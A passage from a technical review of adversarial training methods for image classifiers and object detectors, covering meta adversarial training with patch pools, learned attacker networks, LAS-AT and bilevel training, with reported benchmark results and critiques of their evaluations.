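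To test their finished networks, Metzen and colleagues searched for each patch in 2,500 steps, with 64 images per step. Running that search before every weight update, with training batches of 128 images, would take about 1,250 times as much computation as clean training. Their 11-hour clean run would then take more than a year and a half.

Patches against object detectors, which find and label objects in a scene, can take even longer to generate. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, needed about 3.5 hours per patch. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours with the usual method and about 4.5 hours per patch with their own faster method.

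One way to reduce computation is to make a set of patches once and paste them onto training images at random. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) reported that, on driving scenes, training against new patches optimised for five steps took five times as long as clean training, while reusing a fixed pool added almost no time.

But networks overfit to a fixed pool of patches, as they do to fixed universal perturbations. Lee and colleagues trained a detector on 50 precomputed patches. These patches hid 62.1% of objects from the detector before training and 16.2% after. New patches that they made against the trained detector hid 58.8%.

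One weight update changes the network only slightly, so meta adversarial training (MAT) starts the next search from a patch that worked well before the update.

### REPTILE: learning where to start

MAT improves its starting points with REPTILE, a meta-learning algorithm that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, designed for the weights of neural networks. It looks for initial weights from which a network can learn any of a family of related tasks in a few steps. REPTILE repeats three operations:

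1. Pick a task at random.
2. Starting from the current initial weights φ, take k training steps on that task, which gives the weights φ̃.
3. Move the initial weights part of the way there: φ ← φ + σ(φ̃ − φ), with σ between 0 and 1.

A good starting point for training differs from a good average solution. In one example from the REPTILE paper, each task is to fit a sine wave of random amplitude and phase. These waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on all the tasks at once learns to output zero. A network trained with REPTILE also outputs roughly zero at first, but it can fit a new wave closely after 32 training steps on ten points from that wave.

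With one inner step (k = 1), the average REPTILE update is an ordinary gradient step on the average loss, so the algorithm is equivalent to training on all tasks together. Nichol and colleagues showed that with more steps, the update gains a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so a step on one batch also helps on the others. For small inner steps of size α, the weight of this term relative to the ordinary gradient is α(k − 1)/2.

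In MAT, the "weights" that REPTILE learns are the pixels of a patch, and each "task" is to fool the current classifier on one image. The derivation does not carry over exactly, because MAT moves along gradient signs and uses the same image and position in all its inner steps. With a repeated sample, the extra term favours patches from which the loss rises steeply, but does not favour agreement between images. Any such agreement has to come from refining the same patch on many different images during training.

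### One training step

Metzen and colleagues call each stored starting point a meta-patch, written Ξ. For every training image, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw F meta-patches at random, each with a random position. Paste each onto the image and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Starting from this Ξ, take K sign steps to refine the patch on this image, and keep its pixels between 0 and 1. Call the result ξ.
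3. Paste ξ onto the image and update the classifier's weights on it, with the correct label.
4. Move the meta-patch a fraction σ of the way towards the refined patch: Ξ ← (1 − σ)Ξ + σξ.

The algorithm draws a meta-patch for each image in a batch. If it draws the same one for several images, it averages their refined patches before step 4. The trained classifier is an ordinary network and needs no adaptation at test time.

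For example, suppose a pixel of a meta-patch has the value 0.40, the step size is 0.02, K is 5 and all five steps go up. The refined pixel is 0.50, and the classifier trains on that value. With σ = 0.25, the stored pixel becomes 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.425.

If the next image pushes the pixel the other way, five steps down take it from 0.425 to 0.325, and the stored value returns to 0.40. With σ = 1, the stored value would have jumped to 0.50 and back. A small σ lets the classifier train on a strong patch without any single image changing the stored patch much.

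UAT is the special case with K = 1, σ = 1 and one patch. The pixel would move from 0.40 to 0.42, the classifier would train on 0.42, and the next update would start from 0.42. The timing still differs slightly, because UAT refines its perturbation on one batch and uses it to train the classifier on the next.

Step 2 refines the patch on a single image, so ξ suits that image better than it suits others. Metzen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce random variation, and they expect the bias to be small for K up to 10.

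### A pool of 1,000 meta-patches

A single meta-patch can get stuck at a local optimum. A problem with 200 classes probably has at least 200 local optima, since for each class some patch pushes images into that class most strongly. MAT therefore keeps a pool of meta-patches. Metzen and colleagues used 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, and the pool takes up only about 7 megabytes.

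Without further measures, many of the patches might end up exploiting the same weakness. MAT fixes three properties of each meta-patch at the start of training to keep them different:

- **A target class.** The refinement steps push the image towards this class, instead of away from the correct one. The algorithm hands out the classes in rotation, so each of the 200 gets five meta-patches.
- **A step size.** The algorithm draws it at random between 0.0001 and 0.1, with each factor of ten equally likely. Large steps explore widely and small ones make fine adjustments.
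- **A starting picture.** The meta-patch begins as a training image of the target class, shrunk to the size of the patch. A meta-patch that targets "orange" starts as a small picture of an orange.

The smallest step sizes barely change a patch. With a step of 0.0001, five steps move a pixel by at most 0.0005, and with σ = 0.25 the stored value moves by at most 0.000125 per visit. A meta-patch gets about 7,500 visits in a full run. A pixel could cross most of its range only if nearly every visit moved it in the same direction, so some patches in the pool probably stay close to the original pictures throughout training.

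### Four attacks on the finished networks

Metzen and colleagues tested with four attacks, all versions of PGD that optimise one patch for all images, with new images and positions at every step. None starts from a meta-patch, because doing so might have biased the test.

- The random-start attack begins with noise.
- The image-start attack begins with a shrunken photograph.
- The low-frequency attack filters fine detail out of the patch. This restricts the attacker in principle, but the smoother search often finds stronger patches.
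- The transfer attack runs after every epoch of training and starts from whichever earlier patch now does the most damage. It can find patches that still work but that a new search would miss.

For each of the first three, they tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum on every network and kept the lowest accuracy. The patch measured 24 by 24 pixels, or 14% of the image. All figures are averages over five training runs:

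| Training | Clean | Random start | Image start | Low-frequency | Transfer | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| PGD, one patch per image | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Shared, 128 images per patch | 58% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| UAT | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

The UAT results show why one attack is not enough. With random starts alone, the network's accuracy under attack is 41%, which suggests it is fairly robust, but an attack that starts from a photograph cuts accuracy to 9%. The transfer attack cuts it to 12%, so some patches from earlier in training led to successful attacks that a new random start did not find. This may mean that UAT networks lose their robustness to earlier patterns, but the attack optimises those patches further, so it is not a clean measure of forgetting.

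Attack settings mattered almost as much as the starting point. Against the PGD and shared networks, attacks from a random start found an effective patch with only a few combinations of step size and momentum. A test with one fixed setting could easily have missed these combinations, and Metzen and colleagues suspect that some earlier work overestimated robustness for this reason.

Meta adversarial training (MAT) raised clean accuracy by four points over clean training, whereas adversarial training against small changes to every pixel usually lowers it. Part of the gain probably comes from the patches covering part of the image, which works as data augmentation. Training with patches of plain noise raised clean accuracy by two points, but that network had only 2% accuracy under the strongest attack.

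To check for gradient masking, Metzen and colleagues ran Patch-RS, a gradient-free random search from *Sparse-RS* (2020). Under this attack, MAT kept 56.9% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for UAT and 22.9% for PGD training. Patch-RS did less damage than the best gradient attack to every network, so the result gives no evidence of masking in MAT, but the search was too weak to be a demanding test. MAT also beat the other methods at every patch size below 40 by 40 pixels.

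### How the baselines were set up

Metzen and colleagues ran the rival methods as configurations of MAT. PGD training, for instance, is MAT with random starts, σ = 0 and one draw from the pool. This keeps the network and the training schedule the same for all methods, but it also applies choices made for MAT to the rivals.

The step size is the clearest case. PGD training used a step size drawn for each image from MAT's range of 0.0001 to 0.1. Half of the draws are below about 0.003, and five such steps move a pixel by less than about 4/255. MAT can accumulate many small steps in its stored patches, whereas PGD training restarts from noise each time. The PGD network therefore trained on patches very close to random noise for half of its images, so its 6% is weak evidence about PGD training against patches in general.

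Shared training used steps of 0.2, large enough to reach any pixel value within five steps, and UAT used steps of 0.01. Metzen and colleagues tuned these values only a little and acknowledged that others might have done better. MAT needs no such tuning, which is an advantage in practice, but the gap between 53% and 9% partly reflects that MAT covers many step sizes while the other methods each got only one.

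The same question hangs over their test with universal perturbations. With a limit of 20/255 on Tiny ImageNet, the results were:

| Training | Clean | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55% | 3% |
| PGD | 48% | 21% |
| UAT | 46% | 17% |
| MAT | 48% | 39% |

MAT again did clearly best. UAT did worse than PGD training, although Shafahi and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that Shafahi's UAT moved the perturbation by the full ε at each update, while this version moved it by about an eighth of ε. Metzen and colleagues left out shared training because they found no stable settings for it.

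### Which parts of MAT matter

The paper's ablations, experiments that each change one part of the method, tell a different story from its title:

| Version of MAT | Clean | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59% | 53% |
| Patches start as noise | 58% | 23% |
| One refinement step (K = 1) | 58% | 45% |
| One random draw (F = 1) | 58% | 48% |
| No target classes | 58% | 50% |
| Meta-patch replaced by refined patch (σ = 1) | 58% | 50% |

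Starting the meta-patches as noise lowers robust accuracy by 30 points, far more than any other change. Setting σ to 1, which removes REPTILE's partial move, lowers it by only three. With K = 1, the algorithm no longer meta-learns in Nichol's sense, because a single inner step is the same as joint training. That version still reaches 45%, 36 points above UAT, compared with a 44-point lead for full MAT. Most of the advantage therefore comes from other differences between the two methods, such as the pool and the pictures it starts from.

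Real pictures probably help so much because the strongest patches that Metzen and colleagues found against other networks often looked like the class they were meant to imitate. One that made the shared network mistake a chimpanzee for an orange resembled an orange. A short search that starts from noise is unlikely to find such a picture. MAT with noise starts kept 56% accuracy against random-start attacks, but only 32% against image starts and 26% against low-frequency patches.

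The image-start attack and the meta-patches both begin with shrunken photographs, so the full method may score well partly because it trained on the kind of start that the test uses. The method's result against Patch-RS is some evidence against this explanation, but an attack from a third kind of start would be a better check.

The pool and the meta-learning also help when the meta-perturbations do not start from pictures. In the experiment with universal perturbations, every meta-perturbation started as noise, and MAT still scored 18 points higher than PGD training. Metzen and colleagues did not repeat the ablations in that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from REPTILE and how much from keeping 1,000 starting points.

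Each MAT training step needs K + 1 gradient computations, the same as PGD training, plus F forward passes to choose a meta-patch. On one graphics card, MAT took about two days on Tiny ImageNet, an hour more than PGD training, while clean training took 11 hours. Given the ablation, K = 1 looks like a good compromise, since it needs about a third of the gradient computations and loses eight points.

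### Traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues also trained YOLOv3, an object detector, to find traffic lights in street scenes. The patch covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a real light. They measured recall, the share of real lights the detector finds, and mean average precision (mAP), a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that are not there. The pool held only ten meta-patches because the data set has four classes. The default version initialised them with noise and used K = 3. All the detectors had an mAP of 0.41 on clean images.

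| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| MAT, default | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| MAT, image starts | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MAT, K = 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| MAT, K = 1, one meta-patch | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

UAT is as good as MAT, or slightly better, at preventing patches from hiding real lights. However, attacks on the UAT detector made it report traffic lights on or near the patch, and the patches often looked like traffic lights. MAT with image starts was much less vulnerable to these false detections.

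Here the number of refinement steps matters more than the starting images. Starting from images adds only 0.03 to the mAP under attack, while going from one refinement step to three adds 0.08. With K = 1, MAT does no better than UAT. So the finding that starting images matter most holds for classification on Tiny ImageNet, but may not hold elsewhere.

The version in the last row differs from UAT only in σ (0.25 instead of 1) and step size (a single random draw instead of 0.01), but its attacked mAP is 0.17, against 0.26 for UAT. Since these two settings can make that much difference, better settings might also have narrowed the gap between MAT and the baselines.

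### What later work has added

None of the later studies described here retrained MAT, so the evidence bears on its ingredients one at a time.

The idea that a learned start makes a short attack stronger has held up. Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, learned one starting perturbation for all CIFAR-10 images and took a single FGSM step from it for each image. Their meta-learner optimises the loss after that step, so it must differentiate through the step, which REPTILE avoids. On a ResNet-18, accuracy fell to 20.3%, compared with 41.4% under plain FGSM. A start learned on one network worked almost as well on six others. The attack may have had an unfair advantage, because their written algorithm clips the start to the limit ε but doesn't clip again after the final step, so the total perturbation could reach 2ε. They attacked only fixed networks and left adversarial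 training for future work.

The starting point also matters in attacks on much larger models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) studies universal perturbations that push multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, towards a chosen target. With few images per target, a search that starts from zero tends to overfit to those images, and a starting point meta-learned over many targets gives stronger attacks.

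Bayer and colleagues tested the value of keeping many patches by alternating, over several rounds, between making patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv10 and training the detector on them. When each round used only the three newest patches, the detector became less robust to the previous round's patches. Adding all earlier patches to the training set removed this effect. This is direct evidence of the forgetting that a pool should prevent, though the experiment used a detector rather than a classifier, and the patches stayed fixed once made. Training restored only part of the performance lost to new patches, and they concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

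MAT places the patch at random positions, and its only search over positions comes from its F draws. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) learns a distribution of harmful positions and trains face recognition networks on samples from it. On one network, this reduced the success rate of an attack that optimises only the position from 84.3% to 1.6%. Training on random positions gave less protection, so a better search over positions might improve MAT.

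Much of the field has turned to other kinds of defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) groups eight defences into those that locate patches, those that rely on known properties of patches and those that use generative models, with no category for adversarial training.

Another defence, double masking, uses no attacks during training and gives a guarantee. It covers parts of an image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence's output is provably correct for every patch up to the chosen size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains the classifier on images covered with these pairs of masks, because the defence fails on traffic signs without such training. The guarantee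 covers only images that pass the check, but unlike MAT's 53%, it does not depend on how hard a tester searched for a patch.

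## Attacks produced by a trained network

MAT stores what it learns about attacks as a pool of patches. A neural network can store similar information in its weights and produce a perturbation for any image in one or two passes. The classifier trains on these perturbations while the attacker network trains to make them more harmful. The main hope is that these attacks will be as strong as PGD's but need fewer gradient computations.

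### Training a classifier and an attacker together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, replaced the PGD loop with a convolutional network g with weights φ. Its last layer applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by ε. The output therefore always stays within the allowed set. The objective is Mądry's, except that the attacker now searches over φ instead of over a separate δ for each image:

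min over θ of max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + g(A; φ), y) ]

A is the information that the attacker network receives, and the three versions of the method differ in it:

- The image-only attacker receives the image x.
- The gradient attacker receives x and the gradient of the classifier's loss at x.
- The two-step attacker runs the gradient attacker twice with the same weights. The second run receives the perturbed image and a new gradient computed there, and the method adds the two outputs and projects the sum back into the allowed set.

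A training step with the gradient attacker goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the clean images and compute the loss gradient for each image.
2. Feed the images and gradients to the attacker, which returns the perturbations.
3. Run the classifier on the perturbed images and compute the loss.
4. Update φ to raise this loss and θ to lower it.

FGSM is nearly a special case of the gradient attacker. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.2), the loss gradient with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.31). A network that multiplies this by 10, applies tanh and scales by ε = 0.1 outputs about (−0.1, +0.1), the FGSM attack. On a curved loss the attacker can improve on FGSM, because step 4 uses the gradient at the attacked input. If the gradient at the clean input often points the wrong way for a certain kind of image, the attacker can learn to correct for this.

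### Why the attacker needs the gradient

Jiang and colleagues tested a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Clean training took 107 seconds per epoch.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |
| Image-only attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |

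Training against the image-only attacker produced a classifier that was practically an ordinary network. The worst perturbation depends on the image, its label and the classifier's current weights, but this attacker receives only the image. Against the linear classifier, it would have to infer the class from the image and encode the signs of the classifier's weights. If a weight changes sign, the loss gradient changes at once, but the image-only attacker needs several updates to catch up. Meanwhile, the classifier only has to resist one predictable perturbation per image.

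Jiang and colleagues report that training with the image-only attacker was severely unstable. A smaller attacker that shrinks the image internally was also unstable until they added a connection from the input directly to its last layer. Even with full information, the two networks can cycle without converging.

An attacker trained by gradient can miss the same failures as PGD. On the one-coordinate network that defeats FGSM, an attacker whose output starts near zero would also move to δ = −0.1. Its training gradient there still points in the same direction, so it would never find the failure at δ = +0.1.

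### How much better than PGD training?

Training with the two-step attacker took 39% less time per epoch than PGD training, but still 7.6 times as long as clean training. Much of that time was spent on the attacker. Even the image-only version, which computes no extra gradients for the attack, took 2.8 times as long as clean training.

The gain in accuracy is less secure. Jiang and colleagues copied the 47.04% for PGD training from Mądry's published network, which had a different training schedule. For CIFAR-100 they trained their own PGD baseline. Later, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, trained the same type of network with PGD and early stopping. Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy, because robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training. Their PGD baseline matches the two-step attacker on both datasets:

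| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, baseline of Jiang and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% | 62.68% | 23.75% |
| PGD with early stopping | 85.17% | 55.08% | 60.89% | 31.69% |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 60.95% | 31.03% |

The test settings differ slightly between the papers, so gaps of less than a point mean little. But the seven-point lead over PGD training disappears once PGD training has a good stopping rule. Perhaps the trained attacker mainly reduced the loss of robustness late in training, which early stopping avoids more simply.

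The 20-step test was also too weak. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 51.17% to 47.72% for the classifier trained with the gradient attacker and from 54.32% to 52.12% for the one trained with the two-step attacker. Classifiers trained with the smaller attacker did much worse under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which maximises the gap between the highest wrong class's score and the correct class's score. The gradient version scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD but 42.72% under CW.

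The attackers were strong for the number of gradients they used. The gradient attacker cut its own classifier's accuracy to 49.68% with a single gradient, while 20 steps of PGD cut it only to 51.17%. The method's best-supported advantage is therefore speed, but free adversarial training had already matched PGD training in about the time clean training takes.

### One small update rule for every pixel

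Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept PGD's ten steps and gradients but used a small network to set how far each step moves. To check whether better-optimised attacks help, they first trained on MNIST with each PGD step size chosen by line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. This raised accuracy under PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. But line search needs many extra loss computations, so they looked for a way to learn good steps.

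Their rule is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step. It treats every pixel value separately, with the same weights but a separate memory of ten numbers:

memory ← tanh(U · gradient + W · memory)

move = tanh(V · memory)

After each move, the usual projection returns the image to the allowed set. U and V have ten weights each and W has 100, so the attacker has 120 weights. L2LDA, an earlier learned attacker from Jang and colleagues (2019), generates perturbations with a convolutional network of 500,944 weights.

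Xiong and Hsieh adapted the rule to the inner loop in two ways. First, they removed the constant terms that such networks usually include. Near a maximum, the gradient approaches zero and the attack should stop moving, but a constant inside tanh would keep pushing it away. Ten steps are too few for the network to learn that the constant should be zero.

Second, they trained the rule on the loss after every step, weighting the loss after step t by t. With ten steps, the last step has 10/55, or 18%, of the total weight, and the first five together have 27%. The rule therefore learns to raise the loss early as well as at the end.

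They substituted the rule for PGD in both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and tested each CIFAR-10 network with five attacks. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy under any of them:

| Training | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, worst | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.11% | 40.75% | 86.28% | 45.13% |
| PGD, learned rule | 81.22% | 42.89% | 85.92% | 45.98% |
| TRADES | 78.08% | 45.94% | 85.89% | 52.68% |
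| TRADES, learned rule | 80.76% | 47.23% | 84.21% | 54.11% |
| L2LDA | 77.47% | 34.27% | 85.30% | 44.19% |

The learned rule adds between 0.9 and 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Each figure is the lowest of five runs, so the comparison is conservative but doesn't show how much the runs varied. The five tests did not include AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

The learned rule also makes a short attack stronger. On the PGD-trained VGG-16, ten learned steps reduced accuracy to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten PGD steps and 40.75% for 100. But training takes about twice as long as with plain PGD, because each batch also trains the rule through all ten steps. It is still much faster than L2LDA, taking 269 seconds per epoch compared with 1,972. Xiong and Hsieh therefore use more computation to get a stronger attack, whereas Jiang and colleagues compute fewer gradients to save time.

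### A network that chooses the attack's settings

LAS-AT keeps the PGD update rule and trains a second network to choose its settings. For each image, this strategy network outputs probabilities for the values of three settings: the perturbation limit ε (3/255 to 15/255), the step size (1/255 to 6/255) and the number of steps (3 to 15). The method samples a value for each setting, runs PGD with those values and trains the classifier on the result. The sampled ε can exceed the 8/255 limit used in testing.

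The number of steps is a whole number, so no gradient can flow from the classifier's loss back to that choice. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It draws a choice, observes a reward, and changes the network's weights in proportion to the reward so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. The reward has three parts:

- The classifier's loss on the attacked image.
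- How well the classifier resists a standard ten-step PGD attack after one weight update on that image, with a weight of 2.
- How well the updated classifier does on the clean image, with a weight of 4.

The second and third parts reward settings that help training, even if those settings do less damage at the time. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only the first part, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06%, compared with 49.89% with all three.

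The original LAS-AT paper included AutoAttack results, unlike the original papers on the other two methods. On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, the strategy network improved three base methods, including AWP, which also perturbs the classifier's weights in a harmful direction during training.

| Base method | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with strategy network | AutoAttack, with strategy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
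| PGD training | 85.17% | 51.69% | 86.23% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% | 53.40% | 85.24% | 54.15% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 53.90% | 87.74% | 55.52% |

These gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points are the best-tested evidence that training an attacker helps. With AWP, the strategy network also improved clean accuracy by 2.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 13.78% to 16.74%.

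Early in training, the strategy network chose from the whole range of perturbation limits. Later it mostly chose a few large ones, so the classifier trained first on attacks of mixed strength and then on strong ones. Earlier methods used a similar progression set by hand. LAS-AT also outperformed random search over the same settings, which suggests that varied attacks alone do not explain the gain.

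Training the strategy network adds moderately to training time if the network is updated infrequently. On a ResNet-18, PGD training took 261 minutes. LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes when it updated the strategy network at every classifier step, and 365 minutes when it did so once every 40 steps. (The paper gives the update ratio the other way round, but only this reading fits its timings.) The faster version was also slightly more robust, with 54.29% accuracy under ten-step PGD compared with 53.71% for the slower one.

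### What stronger tests found

The most striking result for a trained attacker comes from a combination. Jiang and colleagues joined their gradient attacker to adversarial interpolation training (AIT), a method by Zhang and Xu. AIT perturbs an image so that its internal features become less like those of another, randomly chosen image. It also moves part of the training label away from the correct class. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues reported:

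| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT | 90.43% | 75.33% | 67.84% | 61.69% |
| AIT with gradient attacker | 91.65% | 80.87% | 79.20% | 73.46% |

A robust accuracy of 79.20% would be extraordinary. The best robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, six years later, reached 64%.

Croce and Hein tested Zhang and Xu's AIT network, which had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, and measured 36.45% under AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports 36.21% for the same model with a different attack. AutoAttack's first component left 71.40% of images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 66.88%. The second component, which targets nine wrong classes in turn, left 37.54%.

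Neither evaluation included the version with the gradient attacker, so its true robustness is unknown. But that version keeps AIT's softened labels and feature-based attack, and Jiang and colleagues tested it with the kinds of attack that had made AIT look more robust than it was. Their CW attack also failed to reveal most of AIT's weakness, leaving plain AIT with 61.69% accuracy. The 79.20% result is therefore not good evidence that trained attackers produce robust classifiers.

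Training an attacker does not always cause gradient masking. Croce and Hein also tested L2LDA, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from a reported 37.40% to 34.95% under AutoAttack, a drop similar to that of Mądry's model. On MNIST, however, L2LDA's accuracy fell from a reported 94.61% to 87.99%, about half a point below Mądry's model, which fell from 89.62% to 88.50%.

Methods can also rank in the opposite order under PGD and AutoAttack. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a rival method, GAIRAT, scored 59.54% under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.49% for LAS-AT. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT scored 40.30%, 13 points below LAS-AT.

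### Why learned attacks are hard to train

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studied learned attack rules as a testing tool. Its method, MAMA, trains a recurrent network against several fixed classifiers that already have defences. That should be easier than attacking a classifier that changes at every step, but two problems still arose.

The first problem is vanishing gradients. When the projection returns a pixel to the limit, a slightly larger or smaller move would have ended at the same place, so the gradient with respect to that move is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. Over many steps, much of the training signal can be lost this way. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient as if the projection had not changed the pixel. This gradient is not strictly correct, but it still gives the attacker a direction to follow.

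The second problem is instability, and the remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the network's output and the sign of the gradient, the direction PGD would take. The network then starts from a rule that works and departs from it only where doing so raises the loss by more than the penalty. Without the penalty, the attack improved more slowly during training and ended up weaker.

Even with these remedies, the learned rule is barely stronger than PGD. With 20 steps against four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, it lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than PGD did. A convolutional attacker that received the gradients lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points less than PGD did.

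Yang and colleagues then combined the learned rule with a known method for choosing varied starting points, and ran it for 100 steps from 20 starts. The combined attack beat AutoAttack on all 12 classifiers they tested, by 0.03 to 0.40 points, with about a quarter of the forward passes. The learned rule added only 0.05 to 0.18 points compared with using the same starting method without it.

These results suggest that a learned rule is unlikely to find much stronger attacks on classifiers that already resist PGD, at least when it can take 20 steps or more. A trained attacker can help more when it has only one or two gradients, or when it varies the attack over the course of training, as LAS-AT does. MAMA did not train any classifiers, so it does not test either use directly.

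### Work since 2024

Few researchers seem to have pursued trained attackers for image classifiers since 2024. The main exception is *The Power of Many*, in which Wang and colleagues return to an attacker that sees only the image, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter. To keep it from adapting to one classifier, they train it for ten epochs, giving the target classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch and freezing them for that epoch. The attacker therefore never trains against a trained classifier. They then freeze the attacker and use it for data augmentation, so classifier training needs no attack gradients.

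On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained this way reached 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% under PGD. That is far above the 0.01% of Jiang's image-only attacker, and the clean accuracy is also well above what PGD training usually gives. But several of the results point to gradient masking or weak tests:

- On CIFAR-100, the classifier scored 19.5% under FGSM and 30.46% under PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Even an undefended network scored higher under PGD than under FGSM, so the PGD test itself was probably weak.
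- On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy was 41.94% under PGD but 82.46% under CW.
- Soft labels, which give some of the target probability to wrong classes, raised one ordinary augmentation method from 3.75% to 44.15% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. That method trains on no attacks at all.

The recipe Wang and colleagues recommend also includes soft labels, so the 48.83% needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack before it counts as evidence that an image-only attacker can work.

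Other recent work adapts the attack without a second network. SORA, for example, calculates its step length from the curvature of the loss. Teymourian and colleagues used it to train classifiers on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits from 4/255 to 16/255 and saw no collapse. At 16/255 it reached 67.66% accuracy on clean images and 27.12% under ten-step PGD, while N-FGSM reached 61.20% and 29.23%.

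## Attacks with a goal of their own: bilevel training

Most of the attacks so far raise the same loss that the weight updates lower. In bilevel training, the attack instead maximises an objective A of its own, and the classifier minimises its training loss L on whatever the attack returns:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*(θ), y) ], where δ*(θ) maximises A(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S

If A is the same as L, this is Mądry's min-max problem. TRADES is also min-max, because its attack maximises the only part of the training loss that depends on δ. Meta adversarial training is not min-max, because its refinement steps push each image towards a chosen wrong class while the classifier minimises its loss on the correct one.

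### The full gradient

The attack δ* depends on the weights, so changing the weights affects the training loss in two ways:

dL/dθ = ∇θL(θ, δ*) + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δL(θ, δ*)

The direct term, ∇θL, is the effect of the weights on the loss with the attack held fixed. PGD training uses only this term. The rest of the gradient is the response term, which multiplies dδ*/dθ, the change in the attack as the weights change, by the slope of the loss with respect to the attack. The factor dδ*/dθ is called the implicit gradient because δ* usually has no formula and is defined only as the solution of the inner problem.

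Leaving out the response term can make a training step move θ in the wrong direction. Suppose the training loss is θ − 2δ and the attack returns δ = θ, as it would if it maximised −(δ − θ)². At θ = 0.5 the loss is −0.5. The direct term is 1 and the response term is 1 × (−2) = −2, so the full gradient is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step that uses only the direct term lowers θ to 0.4. The attack then returns δ = 0.4, and the loss rises to −0.4. A step that uses the full gradient raises θ to 0.6 and lowers the loss to −0.6.

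An attack that maximises this training loss over δ between −1 and 1 returns δ = −1 for every θ. Since δ does not depend on θ, the gradient consists only of the direct term, and lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the loss from 2.5 to 2.4.

More generally, training can drop the response term when the attack exactly maximises the training loss. Without limits on δ, the slope ∇δL is zero at the maximum. With pixel limits, Danskin's theorem covers the case where the best attack is unique. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, conclude that pixel limits make the term necessary even when A equals L, but their optimality conditions imply that it is unnecessary. At an exact maximum, the slope is zero for any pixel strictly inside its limits, and a pixel pressed against a limit stays there when the weights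 change slightly, so the product of slope and movement is zero for every pixel.

The term also disappears, whatever the attack's goal, if a small change in the weights does not change the attack. This happens when every pixel is pushed against a limit. It also happens for almost all weights when the attack takes sign steps from a fixed start, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for FGSM.

### Fast-BAT: differentiating a one-step attack

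Zhang and colleagues started from FGSM-RS, the single-step method with a random start. They showed that its attack is the exact solution of a simplified inner problem, which replaces the attack's objective with a straight-line approximation and adds a penalty for moving far from the start. That approximation uses the sign of the gradient. Their method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself:

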